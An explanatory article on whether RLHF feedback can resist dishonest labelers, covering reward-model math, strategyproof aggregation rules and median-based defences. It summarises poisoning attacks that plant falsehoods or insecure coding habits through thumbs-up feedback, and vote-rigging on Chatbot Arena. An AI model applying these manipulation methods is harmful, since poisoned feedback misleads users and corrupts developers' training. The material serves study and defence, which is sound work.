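# Can feedback channels be made robust to labelers who want to steer model behavior?

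## What does it mean for a labeler to steer a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Companies use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a question with more text like that found on web pages. RLHF is one of several later training stages that teach it to answer in a way people like. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as tact, clarity or fairness. Researchers call the people who supply the judgments annotators, raters or labelers.

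A labeler steers a model by giving insincere feedback to move the trained model toward an outcome they want. Standard RLHF assumes that feedback is sincere. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when labelers disagree, the usual procedure treats the conflict as noise around one shared truth. This gives an opportunity to anyone who wants the model to favour a party, a product or a cause. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists preventing such steering among the field's unsolved problems.

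### From one click to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a seaside town should restrict holiday lets. A labeler sees the question and two answers from the model, and judges which is fairer and more helpful. Answer A sets out both sides, and answer B argues against restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual rating scales. One has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and the other has eight points and doesn't allow a tie. An early project at the AI company Anthropic used the eight-point scale, but its reward model learned only which answer won, not the strength of the preference. That result, called the preference label, only ranks the two answers against each other, so the winner may still be wrong.

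Developers collect many such labels and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

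Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Only the gap between them matters, since adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If 100 labelers compare the two answers and 60 choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. During training, each label pushes the gap toward its own verdict with a force equal to the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite verdict. Once the model predicts A with probability 0.6, the 60 labels for A push with a force of 0.4 each and the 40 labels for B with 0.6 each. Both sides total 24, so the scores stop moving. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore moves it more than a label that agrees.

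In the last step, the developers train the language model (the "policy") to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the starting model gives only A and B, equally often. A's share rises to 60% with $\beta = 1$ and to 88% with $\beta = 5$. If ten of the sixty people who clicked on A had clicked on B instead, the scores would be equal and A's share would stay at 50% for any $\beta$.

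Labels cover a tiny part of what a model may have to say, so the reward model must extrapolate from them to prompts and answers that nobody compared. A labeler who marks one-sided answers as better across a few dozen prompts may thus teach a preference for one-sidedness that extends to other subjects. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but as An and Du note, it also compresses many people's judgments into one policy.

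Developers now have AI models, as well as people, compare answers to produce preference data. Lambert writes that the mix behind the latest models is unknown, though leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Much of the human data comes from professional workers hired through data vendors. Some comes from ordinary users, when a chatbot occasionally shows them two answers and asks them to choose one.

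### Four people who might click on B

The label for B looks the same in the dataset whoever gave it. It may come from a careless labeler, who clicked without reading or had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two feedback datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One labeler had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Calling this careless is a little unfair, since such inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and people have no settled view on many questions.

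A labeler with an unusual view might also choose B sincerely, because they find balanced answers evasive and think B is more helpful. Nothing is wrong with this label, although it looks odd next to the others.

A strategic labeler might own two holiday flats, see that A is the fairer answer, and choose B because a chatbot that argues against restrictions would be good for business. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) models such a person as having their own preferences about the model's behavior, but reporting different ones whenever that produces a model they like better. The labeler can also lie in comparisons that don't include B. Under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by how often they win against all the others, so the flat owner could lower A's rank by marking it as worse than a muddled third answer that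 nobody wants.

Saboteurs have different motives. Some want the model to be bad, and a hired one may not care what it does. A letting agency might pay ten people to choose B, or a political group might agree in a chat room on what to mark down. Kleine Buening and colleagues place this case in a separate line of research, on how to learn from the rest of the data when an adversary has corrupted some fraction of it.

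These differences matter because a defence that works on one of the four can fail on another, or do harm. Showing the same pair twice exposes the careless labeler but not the flat owner, who will look consistent by choosing the answer that favours lets every time. Ghafouri and colleagues concede a similar limitation, that consistency checks cannot identify someone who always reads "helpful" in the same private sense.

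Averaging over many labelers helps with careless clicks to the extent that they fall equally on both sides, but they may not. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the labelers gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging doesn't remove the bias from strategic labels with a common aim, because they all push the result in the same direction.

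Dropping labelers who disagree with the majority removes sincere dissenters first. It may also protect saboteurs, because ten of them assigned to the same pair can be the majority. A rule under which lying brings no advantage works better against the flat owner, but the usual guarantee assumes that only one labeler changes their reports while everyone else's stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a group that coordinates. It also doesn't cover someone who is paid for every false label, since they get the fee whatever the rule does with the label.

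Some defences also depend on labelers being hired staff. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible when the labelers are anonymous users.

### Questions with answers and questions without

Whether anyone can check a label depends on the question. Lambert contrasts asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. The second question has a right answer, so an organiser can mix questions like it in with the rest and see who gets them wrong. This is called a spot check. A label on the poems can only be compared with other people's opinions.

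Many real tasks fall between these two. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts some common ones by the standard that governs them:

- Whether a model has a medication dose right is a matter of fact.
- Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks. A survey can establish that most people find it offensive, but it cannot show that a labeler who answered "not offensive" was lying.
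- Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would largely leave it to the company.
- Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, or decline, is a value question wrapped around a factual one. The result is on record. How the model should handle the subject is not something a record can settle.

This limits spot checks, because they can't settle most of the questions that invite steering. Developers have less need of labelers where answers are easy to verify. In mathematics, as Lambert explains, a program can build a preference pair from a correct solution and an incorrect one. Medicine and other expert fields still need people for factual judgments, and spot checks are useful there. But in the holiday-let question, an organiser could verify the figures in answer B and still have no way to prove that preferring B was dishonest.

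### Honest and representative

The flat owner was asked which answer was fairer and more helpful, so clicking B was a lie. If the question had been "Which do you prefer?", the same click would have been truthful.

Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear what they want from labelers, and distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under "evidence", labelers tell the designers something they do not already know, either a fact or what a community believes. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 work, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and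 did not screen them for agreement. Under "authority", the labelers' verdict counts because they are a randomly chosen, representative group. They act as a sort of "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the company even where no correct answer exists.

What counts as honest labeling depends on the labeler's role. Voting by conscience is right under authority but not under extension, where the job is to report what the designers would say. Vague instructions make it harder to know which is wanted. InstructGPT's labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that anyone could tell from this whose standard to apply. A labeler who wants to steer the model can also use that ambiguity as an excuse.

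Representativeness is a separate requirement from honesty. A hundred flat owners can all answer candidly without representing the town, and a representative sample of residents can still include people who misreport their views. Authority requires a representative panel. Extension does not, because only the designers' views count.

The role given to labelers also determines which defences are legitimate. Under extension, comparing labelers' answers with the designers' own is ordinary quality control. Under authority, or when labels are meant to show what a population prefers, Coyne advises against both that comparison and checks of agreement between labelers, because they remove people whose disagreement the panel is meant to record. An organiser who wants labels with democratic standing therefore has to give up two of the most common tools for catching labelers who lie.

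### What "robust" could mean

A feedback channel might be robust in the sense that no labeler can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule strategyproof, and a weaker version allows a small gain from lying. Strategyproofness does little to ensure that the resulting model is good. Letting one fixed labeler decide everything would be strategyproof, for example, because that person has no reason to lie and the others have no influence to misuse.

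A different standard is bounded damage. The designer assumes that at most a certain share of the labels is false, say 5%, and proves a limit on how much worse those labels can make the trained policy. The limit holds whatever the labelers' motives are, which makes this the natural standard for saboteurs. But the guarantee no longer applies if more labels are false than the designer assumed, and a labeler may still gain by lying even when the damage stays within the limit.

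The remaining sense is detection, in which the organiser identifies the liars and then discounts their labels or stops hiring them. Detection requires something to compare labels with, and the people it wrongly flags are mainly sincere labelers with unusual views. The organiser also has to identify the liars before a model shaped by their labels is in use.

Two families of defence pursue these aims. The first still lets labelers decide what to report, but changes the conditions so that honesty is in their interest. It includes aggregation rules (procedures for combining many people's labels) that limit the effect of exaggeration, spot checks, and peer prediction, which pays labelers according to how their reports relate statistically to those of others. The second tries to avoid relying on reports. It measures involuntary signals, such as brain activity, gaze or the skin's electrical conductance,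 and uses a decoder, a model fitted to earlier recordings, to estimate what the person prefers. Its appeal depends on people being unable to control such signals easily. Even if they can't, the signals can at best reveal the labeler's own response to an answer, and under Coyne's extension model that is not what the designers asked for.

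## How far can a few dishonest labelers move a model?

Every defence against steering takes money, discards labels or makes the model fit people's wishes less well. Whether a defence is worth having depends on how much harm dishonest labels would do without it. In theory and in experiments, a few dishonest labels can do a great deal of harm, mostly where the other labelers have expressed no preference or are nearly indifferent. There is far less evidence that real labelers try to steer models.

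### A profitable lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing RLHF methods give labelers an incentive to lie, using an example small enough to work by hand. They describe each answer by numerical features and each labeler by how much weight they give each feature. An answer's utility to a labeler is the sum of each feature times the labeler's weight for it.

In the holiday-let question, the first feature might be how well an answer serves flat owners, and the second how well it serves residents. The flat owner has weights (1, 0) and a resident has weights (0, 1). Answer A, the balanced one, has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0). The method under attack, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's own labels and picks the answer with the highest total utility.

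| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat owner, honest report (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Resident, honest report (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total with honest reports** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Flat owner, false report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with the false report** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

A wins if everyone reports honestly. But the flat owner can make B win by pretending to dislike anything that serves residents, when the owner actually doesn't care either way. This raises the owner's real utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the resident's from 1/2 to 0.

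Labelers submit clicks, not weights, so an owner can misstate their weights only through their clicks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest owner would choose B over A in about 56% of comparisons, and an owner following the false weights would do so in about 68%. The owner favors B either way, but the false weights also affect other comparisons. When two answers serve owners equally well, an honest owner would effectively choose at random, while the dishonest one marks down whichever is better for residents.

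A rule that favors the worst-off labeler is no safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues test one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, with a second labeler who cares about both features equally. If both labelers are honest, the method picks A, because A gives each of them 1/2 while B gives the second only 3/8. After the same false report, the owner appears to get nothing from A, so the method switches to B.

### One labeler against everyone else

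The lie above reduces the pair's total utility by a quarter. In Proposition 3.4, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which a single liar eliminates almost all of the total utility by pretending to value a feature that nobody cares about.

Suppose there are eleven labelers and three features, and the method caps weights at 1. Ten honest labelers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and ignore the others. The eleventh cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else, so it is worth about 0.1 to each of the ten and about 1 in total. Answer B has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third, which nobody values, so its true total is 0.01.

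The eleventh labeler now claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. B's apparent total rises to 0.99995, just above A's 0.9999, so B wins. The liar gains 0.01, and the group loses 99% of its welfare. Making B's second feature even smaller can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proposition overstates the absolute size of this loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average over labelers, but their proof sums the utilities without dividing by the number of labelers. With the division, welfare in the example falls from about 0.09 to 0.0009. The proportion lost is the same either way, but the harm to each person is smaller than the formula implies and shrinks as the group grows. With 1,001 labelers, each honest labeler would lose only 0.001 under the same construction.

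The lie also works only if the honest labelers care very little. If the ten had weights of 1 instead of 0.1, A's total would be about 10 and no permitted lie could overturn it. In the example, the ten choose A over B only 52.5% of the time, while the liar imitates someone who chooses B 73% of the time. So the proposition describes one labeler who appears to have a strong preference outweighing a group that is close to indifferent. This danger is realistic for the many minor matters on which most people have no strong view, but it doesn't mean that one labeler can ruin any model.

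### Why ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels instead of estimating separate weights for each person, and this gives labelers other ways to gain by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) with showing that standard RLHF implicitly applies the Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. An and Du treat the RLHF objective as the leading example of a training objective that acts as a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

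The flat owner's trick with a muddled third answer works because of the Borda count. Suppose five people compare A, B and the muddled C. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and two flat owners rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B seven and C none. If the owners instead mark A as worse than C, A wins six, B seven and C two, so B comes first.

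Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify an incentive that exists even with two answers. They assume that people choose somewhat inconsistently, so that a person who slightly prefers A picks it only a little more than half the time. They then prove that pooled RLHF has the same overall effect on people's welfare as drawing a labeler at random for each question and following that person's choice. The pull that one labeler exerts toward A is therefore

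$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\nu g}}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the labeler's share of the labels, $g$ is how much more they really like A, and $\nu$ is how far they exaggerate. An honest labeler has $\nu = 1$. The pull keeps growing as $\nu$ rises and never quite reaches its ceiling of $\lambda/2$, so overstating one's preferences always pays, and overstating them further pays more. No report is the best one.

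Dishonest labeling increases influence most for people with mild preferences. A labeler who would honestly choose A 60% of the time can increase their influence nearly fivefold by choosing it almost every time, while one who would honestly choose it 95% of the time can increase theirs by only about a tenth.

It is debatable whether someone who always clicks on the answer they like slightly better is lying. They have said nothing false in the everyday sense, and they look admirably consistent to an organiser. But if everyone does this, the labels no longer show how strongly people feel, and a lukewarm majority outweighs a minority that cares a great deal.

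Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if every labeler always picks their favourite, because there is nothing left to exaggerate. Their proof assumes that the trained model faces the same mix of paired choices as in training and chooses with the probabilities it has learned. A false click for C then makes the model give C in some cases where the liar would rather have had A. In the Borda example, consistent labelers did gain by marking C above A. The model there only ever gives the top-scoring answer, so C never appears and the false click doesn't hurt them. The harder developers train a model toward high scores, the closer they come to the Borda case.

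### What false feedback does to a real language model

These results concern idealised labelers and simple reward functions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested Zephyr-7B-beta, a small language model by current standards. They simulated a chatbot user who wanted to plant a falsehood or a bad habit in the model. The user could choose prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but couldn't write the model's answers. The researchers trained the model on a mix of this feedback and ordinary feedback from a public dataset, then tested it with questions in a different form from the user's prompts.

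| What the researchers tested | False labels | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | Model chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100 added to 10,000 ordinary ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure program code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | Flaw appeared in 60% of solutions |
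| False facts, open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Model kept to its original knowledge |
| False facts, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% of answers contained the falsehood |

In the third row, false labels made up only 1% of the data. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of false labels, not their share. They suggest that the false labels all shift the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. This resembles Proposition 3.4, in that the liar succeeds on a matter nobody else is trying to influence. If so, collecting more feedback on unrelated subjects gives little protection. More honest labels on the same subject should help, but an organiser would have to know which subject to choose.

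The open-ended results are much less alarming, and they are closer to how people use a chatbot. Picking a false statement from two options is a weaker sign of belief than volunteering it. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to override facts it has learned. By that reasoning, it is easier for a labeler to make a chatbot lean toward one side of a debate than to make it state a falsehood, since the model can already produce arguments for either side.

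The training method mattered too. Most of these experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, which overstates the similarity. In all cases the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

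The attack was far stronger when the attacker controlled the answers as well as the ratings. When the researchers inserted false answers directly into the data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. A labeler whose job includes writing model answers is therefore a greater risk than one who only compares them.

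How much of this applies to commercial chatbots depends on how companies use thumbs-up data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers decided against training directly on that data. Models that predicted thumbs-ups agreed well with the developers' main reward model, but they had also learned patterns that had little to do with quality. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot said good night, and seldom rewarded a useful clarifying question. The developers therefore used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. This leaves dishonest users less room to steer the model, though the developers chose it because of problems with honest users' feedback.

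Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, consider a more powerful adversary, who can intercept and change everyone's comparisons before they reach the training system. In their setting, the model keeps producing new behavior for people to compare as it learns. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the adversary can bring the model close to almost any policy the adversary chooses. This doesn't require changing many comparisons, because training soon concentrates on the behavior that looks best and stops collecting comparisons of the alternatives. A corrupt data vendor might have this kind of access, but one labeler among many does not.

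### Rigged votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models with the same kind of comparison that RLHF uses. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. The ranking doesn't train the models, but researchers can use it to measure how far a minority can shift such scores when there are many real votes.

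In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated a dishonest voter using past voting data. The voter could recognise a chosen model's answers with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be one of the two being compared. Changing a model's rank within the top five took between 163 and 3,756 votes. Moving the leader down to second place took 557 votes, about 4% of the number that model already had, and moving the fifth-placed model up to first took 3,127, or about 7%. The voter also had to go through conversations that didn't involve the chosen model, about 35,000 to demote the leader and 206,000 to promote the fifth-placed model.

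Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a voter can avoid most of that waste. Bradley-Terry fitting links all the scores, so a vote between two models also affects the rank of a third. By using every vote, they could raise a model's rank with hundreds of dishonest votes added to about 1.7 million real ones. In one simulation a small model climbed 15 places, whereas some 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one. Scores in a reward model are linked in the same way, so an organiser can't protect the score of answer A by checking only the comparisons that include A.

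These figures assume that the site does little to stop the voter. Chatbot Arena already limited how often people could vote and screened for automated traffic, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on further measures, including logins. As of January 2025, its developers knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

There are certainly motives to vote dishonestly, since a high leaderboard rank is good publicity for the model's maker and people also bet on the results. Struct's *will meta have a 1 ai model this year* lists a betting market that pays out according to the leaderboard, and another on the score at which Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter it, with about $77,500 traded. Anyone who both bets and votes has an outside stake, meaning something to gain from the result besides any pay for voting.

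### Do real labelers misreport?

The experiments show what dishonest labelers could achieve, but the researchers introduced the dishonesty in all of them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites two cases from earlier research as evidence about real people.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, often have to answer screening questions before they can take a job. Hao and Duan give no rate, but they write that a substantial number of workers falsely claim a background, experience or device in order to get better-paid work.

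Here the worker lies to get access to a paid task and may not care what the model does afterwards. The lie can still distort the model, for example when people who have never seen the seaside town claim to live there so they can join a panel meant to represent it.

The other case is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who sometimes overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan interpret this as a way to gain more influence over a platform's combined forecast, which would make it a real example of something similar to the exaggeration that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe. A simpler explanation may be that people forgive a forecaster more readily for predicting rain that never comes than for failing to predict rain that does. In both explanations, the forecaster cares about influence or reputation, not about whether people expect rain.

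Neither case involves someone giving false preference labels to change how a model behaves. The lack of a clear example is only mildly reassuring, because strategic labels look like sincere ones and most organisers have no reason to look for them. The choice of defence depends on the labeler's motive. A worker who lies for pay should stop once honesty pays better. The flat owner may keep lying even then, if a chatbot that argues against restrictions is worth more to them than the payment.

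## Can the rule for combining labels remove the reason to lie?

The flat owner lies because the lie produces a model the owner likes better. An organiser could change the rule for combining labels so that no false label has this effect. Voting theory severely limits such rules when labelers' preferences are unrestricted. Some rules do better, but each depends on a restriction on what people want or on how the model chooses.

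### What the guarantee covers

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a formal definition of strategyproofness. Let $D_i^{*}$ be the labels that labeler $i$ gives when honest, $\tilde{D}_i$ the labels they give when imitating someone with other preferences, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's labels. The rule $f$ turns all the labels into a policy, and $u_i$ is what that policy is really worth to labeler $i$. The rule is strategyproof if

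$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i\big(f(D_i^{*}, D_{-i})\big)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i\big(f(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big)\right]$$

for every labeler, every false preference and every set of labels from the others. Nobody therefore needs to guess what the rest of the panel will do. The inequality compares averages because honest labelers, under the Bradley-Terry formula, choose partly at random. It doesn't cover a labeler who flips selected clicks after seeing how the honest ones fell. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave that case out because it is hard to tell apart from correcting one's own slips.

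A rule is approximately strategyproof, or $\varepsilon$-strategyproof, if lying can raise a labeler's expected utility by at most $\varepsilon$. Most labelers wouldn't bother to lie for a tiny gain, but a hotel chain with a large outside stake might.

### The price of covering every possible preference

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about elections in which voters rank the candidates and a rule picks one winner. If at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. A preference label also compares just two answers, but the trained model can give countless answers.

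Kleine Buening and colleagues carry the theorem over to RLHF by turning any election into a training problem:

1. They take a single prompt and make each candidate a possible answer with a feature of its own.
2. They turn each voter into a labeler whose weights follow the voter's ranking. The top answer is worth 1, the next one just under 1, and the rest close to 0 in the right order.
3. They apply the RLHF rule to these labelers. The answer it selects is the winner of the election.

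If the RLHF rule is strategyproof, the election is too, so it must have either a dictator or at most two possible winners. A dictatorship does badly when everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The $k$ labelers then get a total welfare of about 1 when they could have had almost $k$. A rule with only two possible winners does even worse if everyone wants some other answer. In the worst case, a strategyproof rule therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, however many labels it collects.

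Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. He showed that any such rule that gives voters no reason to lie is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed candidates.

Suppose a flat owner, a hotelier, a tenant, a shopkeeper and a councillor judge answers about holiday lets. Each has a favourite answer that argues their own case, worth 1 to them and 0 to the other four. All five value a balanced answer, A, at 0.99. Choosing A would give an average welfare of 0.99, while choosing any of the favourites would give 0.2. A lottery that picks one of the five at random and follows their first choice also gives 0.2, about a fifth of what was possible, because A is nobody's first choice.

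The proof for lotteries has a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rule which depends on one labeler must choose that labeler's favourite, but it could instead draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between their top two answers. This rule is also strategyproof, since labelers can't do better than naming their real top two, and it would average about 0.6 in the example. If each of the five labelers had two private favourites ahead of A, this rule would never choose A either, so the limit probably still holds with a different example. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that fully describing the strategyproof lotteries for people who care about expected utility is a long-standing open problem.

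The limit is also less serious than it sounds, because the worst case of $1/k$ comes from requiring that no labeler can gain by lying under any combination of preferences, including ones that may never occur. In this example, a rule that added up the reported values would choose A. If reports ran from 0 to 1, no single labeler could prevent that, because A would still have a total of 3.96 after one of them rated it at 0. That rule isn't strategyproof only because labelers can gain by lying under other combinations of preferences.

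### Why a median resists exaggeration

The limit does not apply if everyone's wishes fall along a line. Suppose three labelers each report a number for how far a chatbot should lean toward flat owners. Zero is neutral, and negative numbers mean leaning toward residents. Each labeler wants the result to be as close as possible to the number they actually prefer.

| First two reports | Third report | Mean | Median |
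|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.4 (honest) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | −2 (exaggerated) | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The mean depends on the size of every report, so the third labeler could bring it to exactly −0.4 by reporting −1.7. The median is the middle report. The third labeler is already below it, so reporting a lower number makes no difference. They could move the median only by reporting more than 0.2, which would take it further from what they want. Similarly, the labeler at 0.3 could move it only by reporting less than 0.2, which would take it further from 0.3. The labeler at 0.2 already has the median they want.

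Taking the median reliably removes the reason to lie only when there is a single middle report. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two people who want 0 and 1, where the median is, by the usual convention, the average of their reports. Honest reports give 0.5, but the first person can get 0 by reporting −1. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed adding a fixed, made-up report when needed to make the total odd.

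Two labelers out of three can control the median if they collude. Suppose a hotel chain wants the chatbot to favor restrictions and pays the first labeler to join the third. If both report −2, the median is −2 whatever the remaining labeler does. Moulin also proved that no group can lie to bring the median closer to what every member wants. Here the first labeler, who wanted 0.2, is worse off with the new result and takes part only for the money. In a larger panel, the chain would need more than half of the labelers to put the median anywhere it liked. It may need far fewer to shift the median a long way. If the panel splits 51 to 50 into two distant camps, bribing one labeler in the larger camp moves the median to the other.

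The median can be inaccurate even when every labeler is honest. Hao and Duan analyse labelers who report how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. If one labeler is always right and the rest are not, the best rule would come to rely on that labeler. The median always takes the middle report, so its average error never falls to zero, however long the platform runs.

### A median for reward models

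Kleine Buening and colleagues build an RLHF method around the median and call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed clicks most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own clicks.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeler was following. More clicks make the region smaller.
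3. Take one set of weights from each labeler's region and find the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible selection gives a range of medians.
4. Score each policy by the least favorable median in that range, and choose the policy with the highest score. This is the pessimistic part.

The guarantee depends on developers being able to set the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive, and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative. With an odd number of labelers and perfect estimates, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The method is then exactly strategyproof, because a labeler in the minority can't change the outcome by claiming to care more, and one in the majority already gets the outcome they want.

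Real estimates contain errors, and an error can give a weight the wrong sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a labeler's gain from lying is no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of labels from each labeler and $C$ a constant. The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs shown to labeler $i$ reveal little about some of the things a policy might do. Labelers can't influence it, because the organiser chooses the pairs. Four times as many labels from each person would halve the bound. The formula doesn't tell a developer how many labels are enough, though, since the constant is unspecified and grows quickly with the strength of preference that the method allows for.

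The lie that remains worthwhile is a mild one. Labelers may overstate how much they care about a feature, without changing direction, so that noise doesn't flip the sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this can't make their bound on lost welfare any worse. That bound is

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C_2\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ reflects how well the labelers' comparisons cover the best policy. The part with $C_1$ comes from using a median in place of a mean, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The part with $C_2$ comes from errors in the estimated weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep it steady, an organiser who doubles the panel needs about four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total.

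Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method converges to the best policy as the numbers of labelers and labels grow. This is true only if opinions are roughly symmetrical, because their proof treats the median and the mean of a large panel as nearly equal. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labelers give a feature a weight of 0.2 and the other 400 give it −2. The mean is −0.68, so the best policy lowers the feature. The median is 0.2, so the method raises it, and adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't change either value. Using the median limits the influence of anyone who claims to care ten times as much as the others, even if the claim is true.

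### When features compete for space

The independence assumption lets the method avoid the $1/k$ limit. In the example with five favourites, the model can give only one answer at a time, so giving one person's favourite more often means giving another's less often. Many real features compete in the same way. A short answer about holiday lets may have room for evidence on rents or on jobs, but not both. Suppose three labelers value the two kinds of evidence as follows, and the model includes whichever kind has the higher median.

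| | Rents | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second labeler | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third labeler | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Median with honest reports** | **0.5** | **0.4** |
| First labeler, false report | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Median with the false report** | **0.3** | **0.4** |

If all three labelers report honestly, the answer covers rents, which is worth 0.5 to the first labeler. If the first labeler pretends to have no interest in rents, the answer covers jobs, which is worth 0.6 to them. The total value to all three falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The lie works because the size of a median now matters as well as its sign.

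The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model causes a similar problem. It makes the size of a weight matter even for a single feature, so a weight of 0.3 moves the model further than a weight of 0.2. If the three reports of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.4 are weights on a feature, the labeler at 0.2 wants as much of that feature as possible. They could get more of it by reporting 0.5, which would raise the median from 0.2 to 0.3. They can't push the median past the next labeler's report, but the median no longer guarantees that lying doesn't help.

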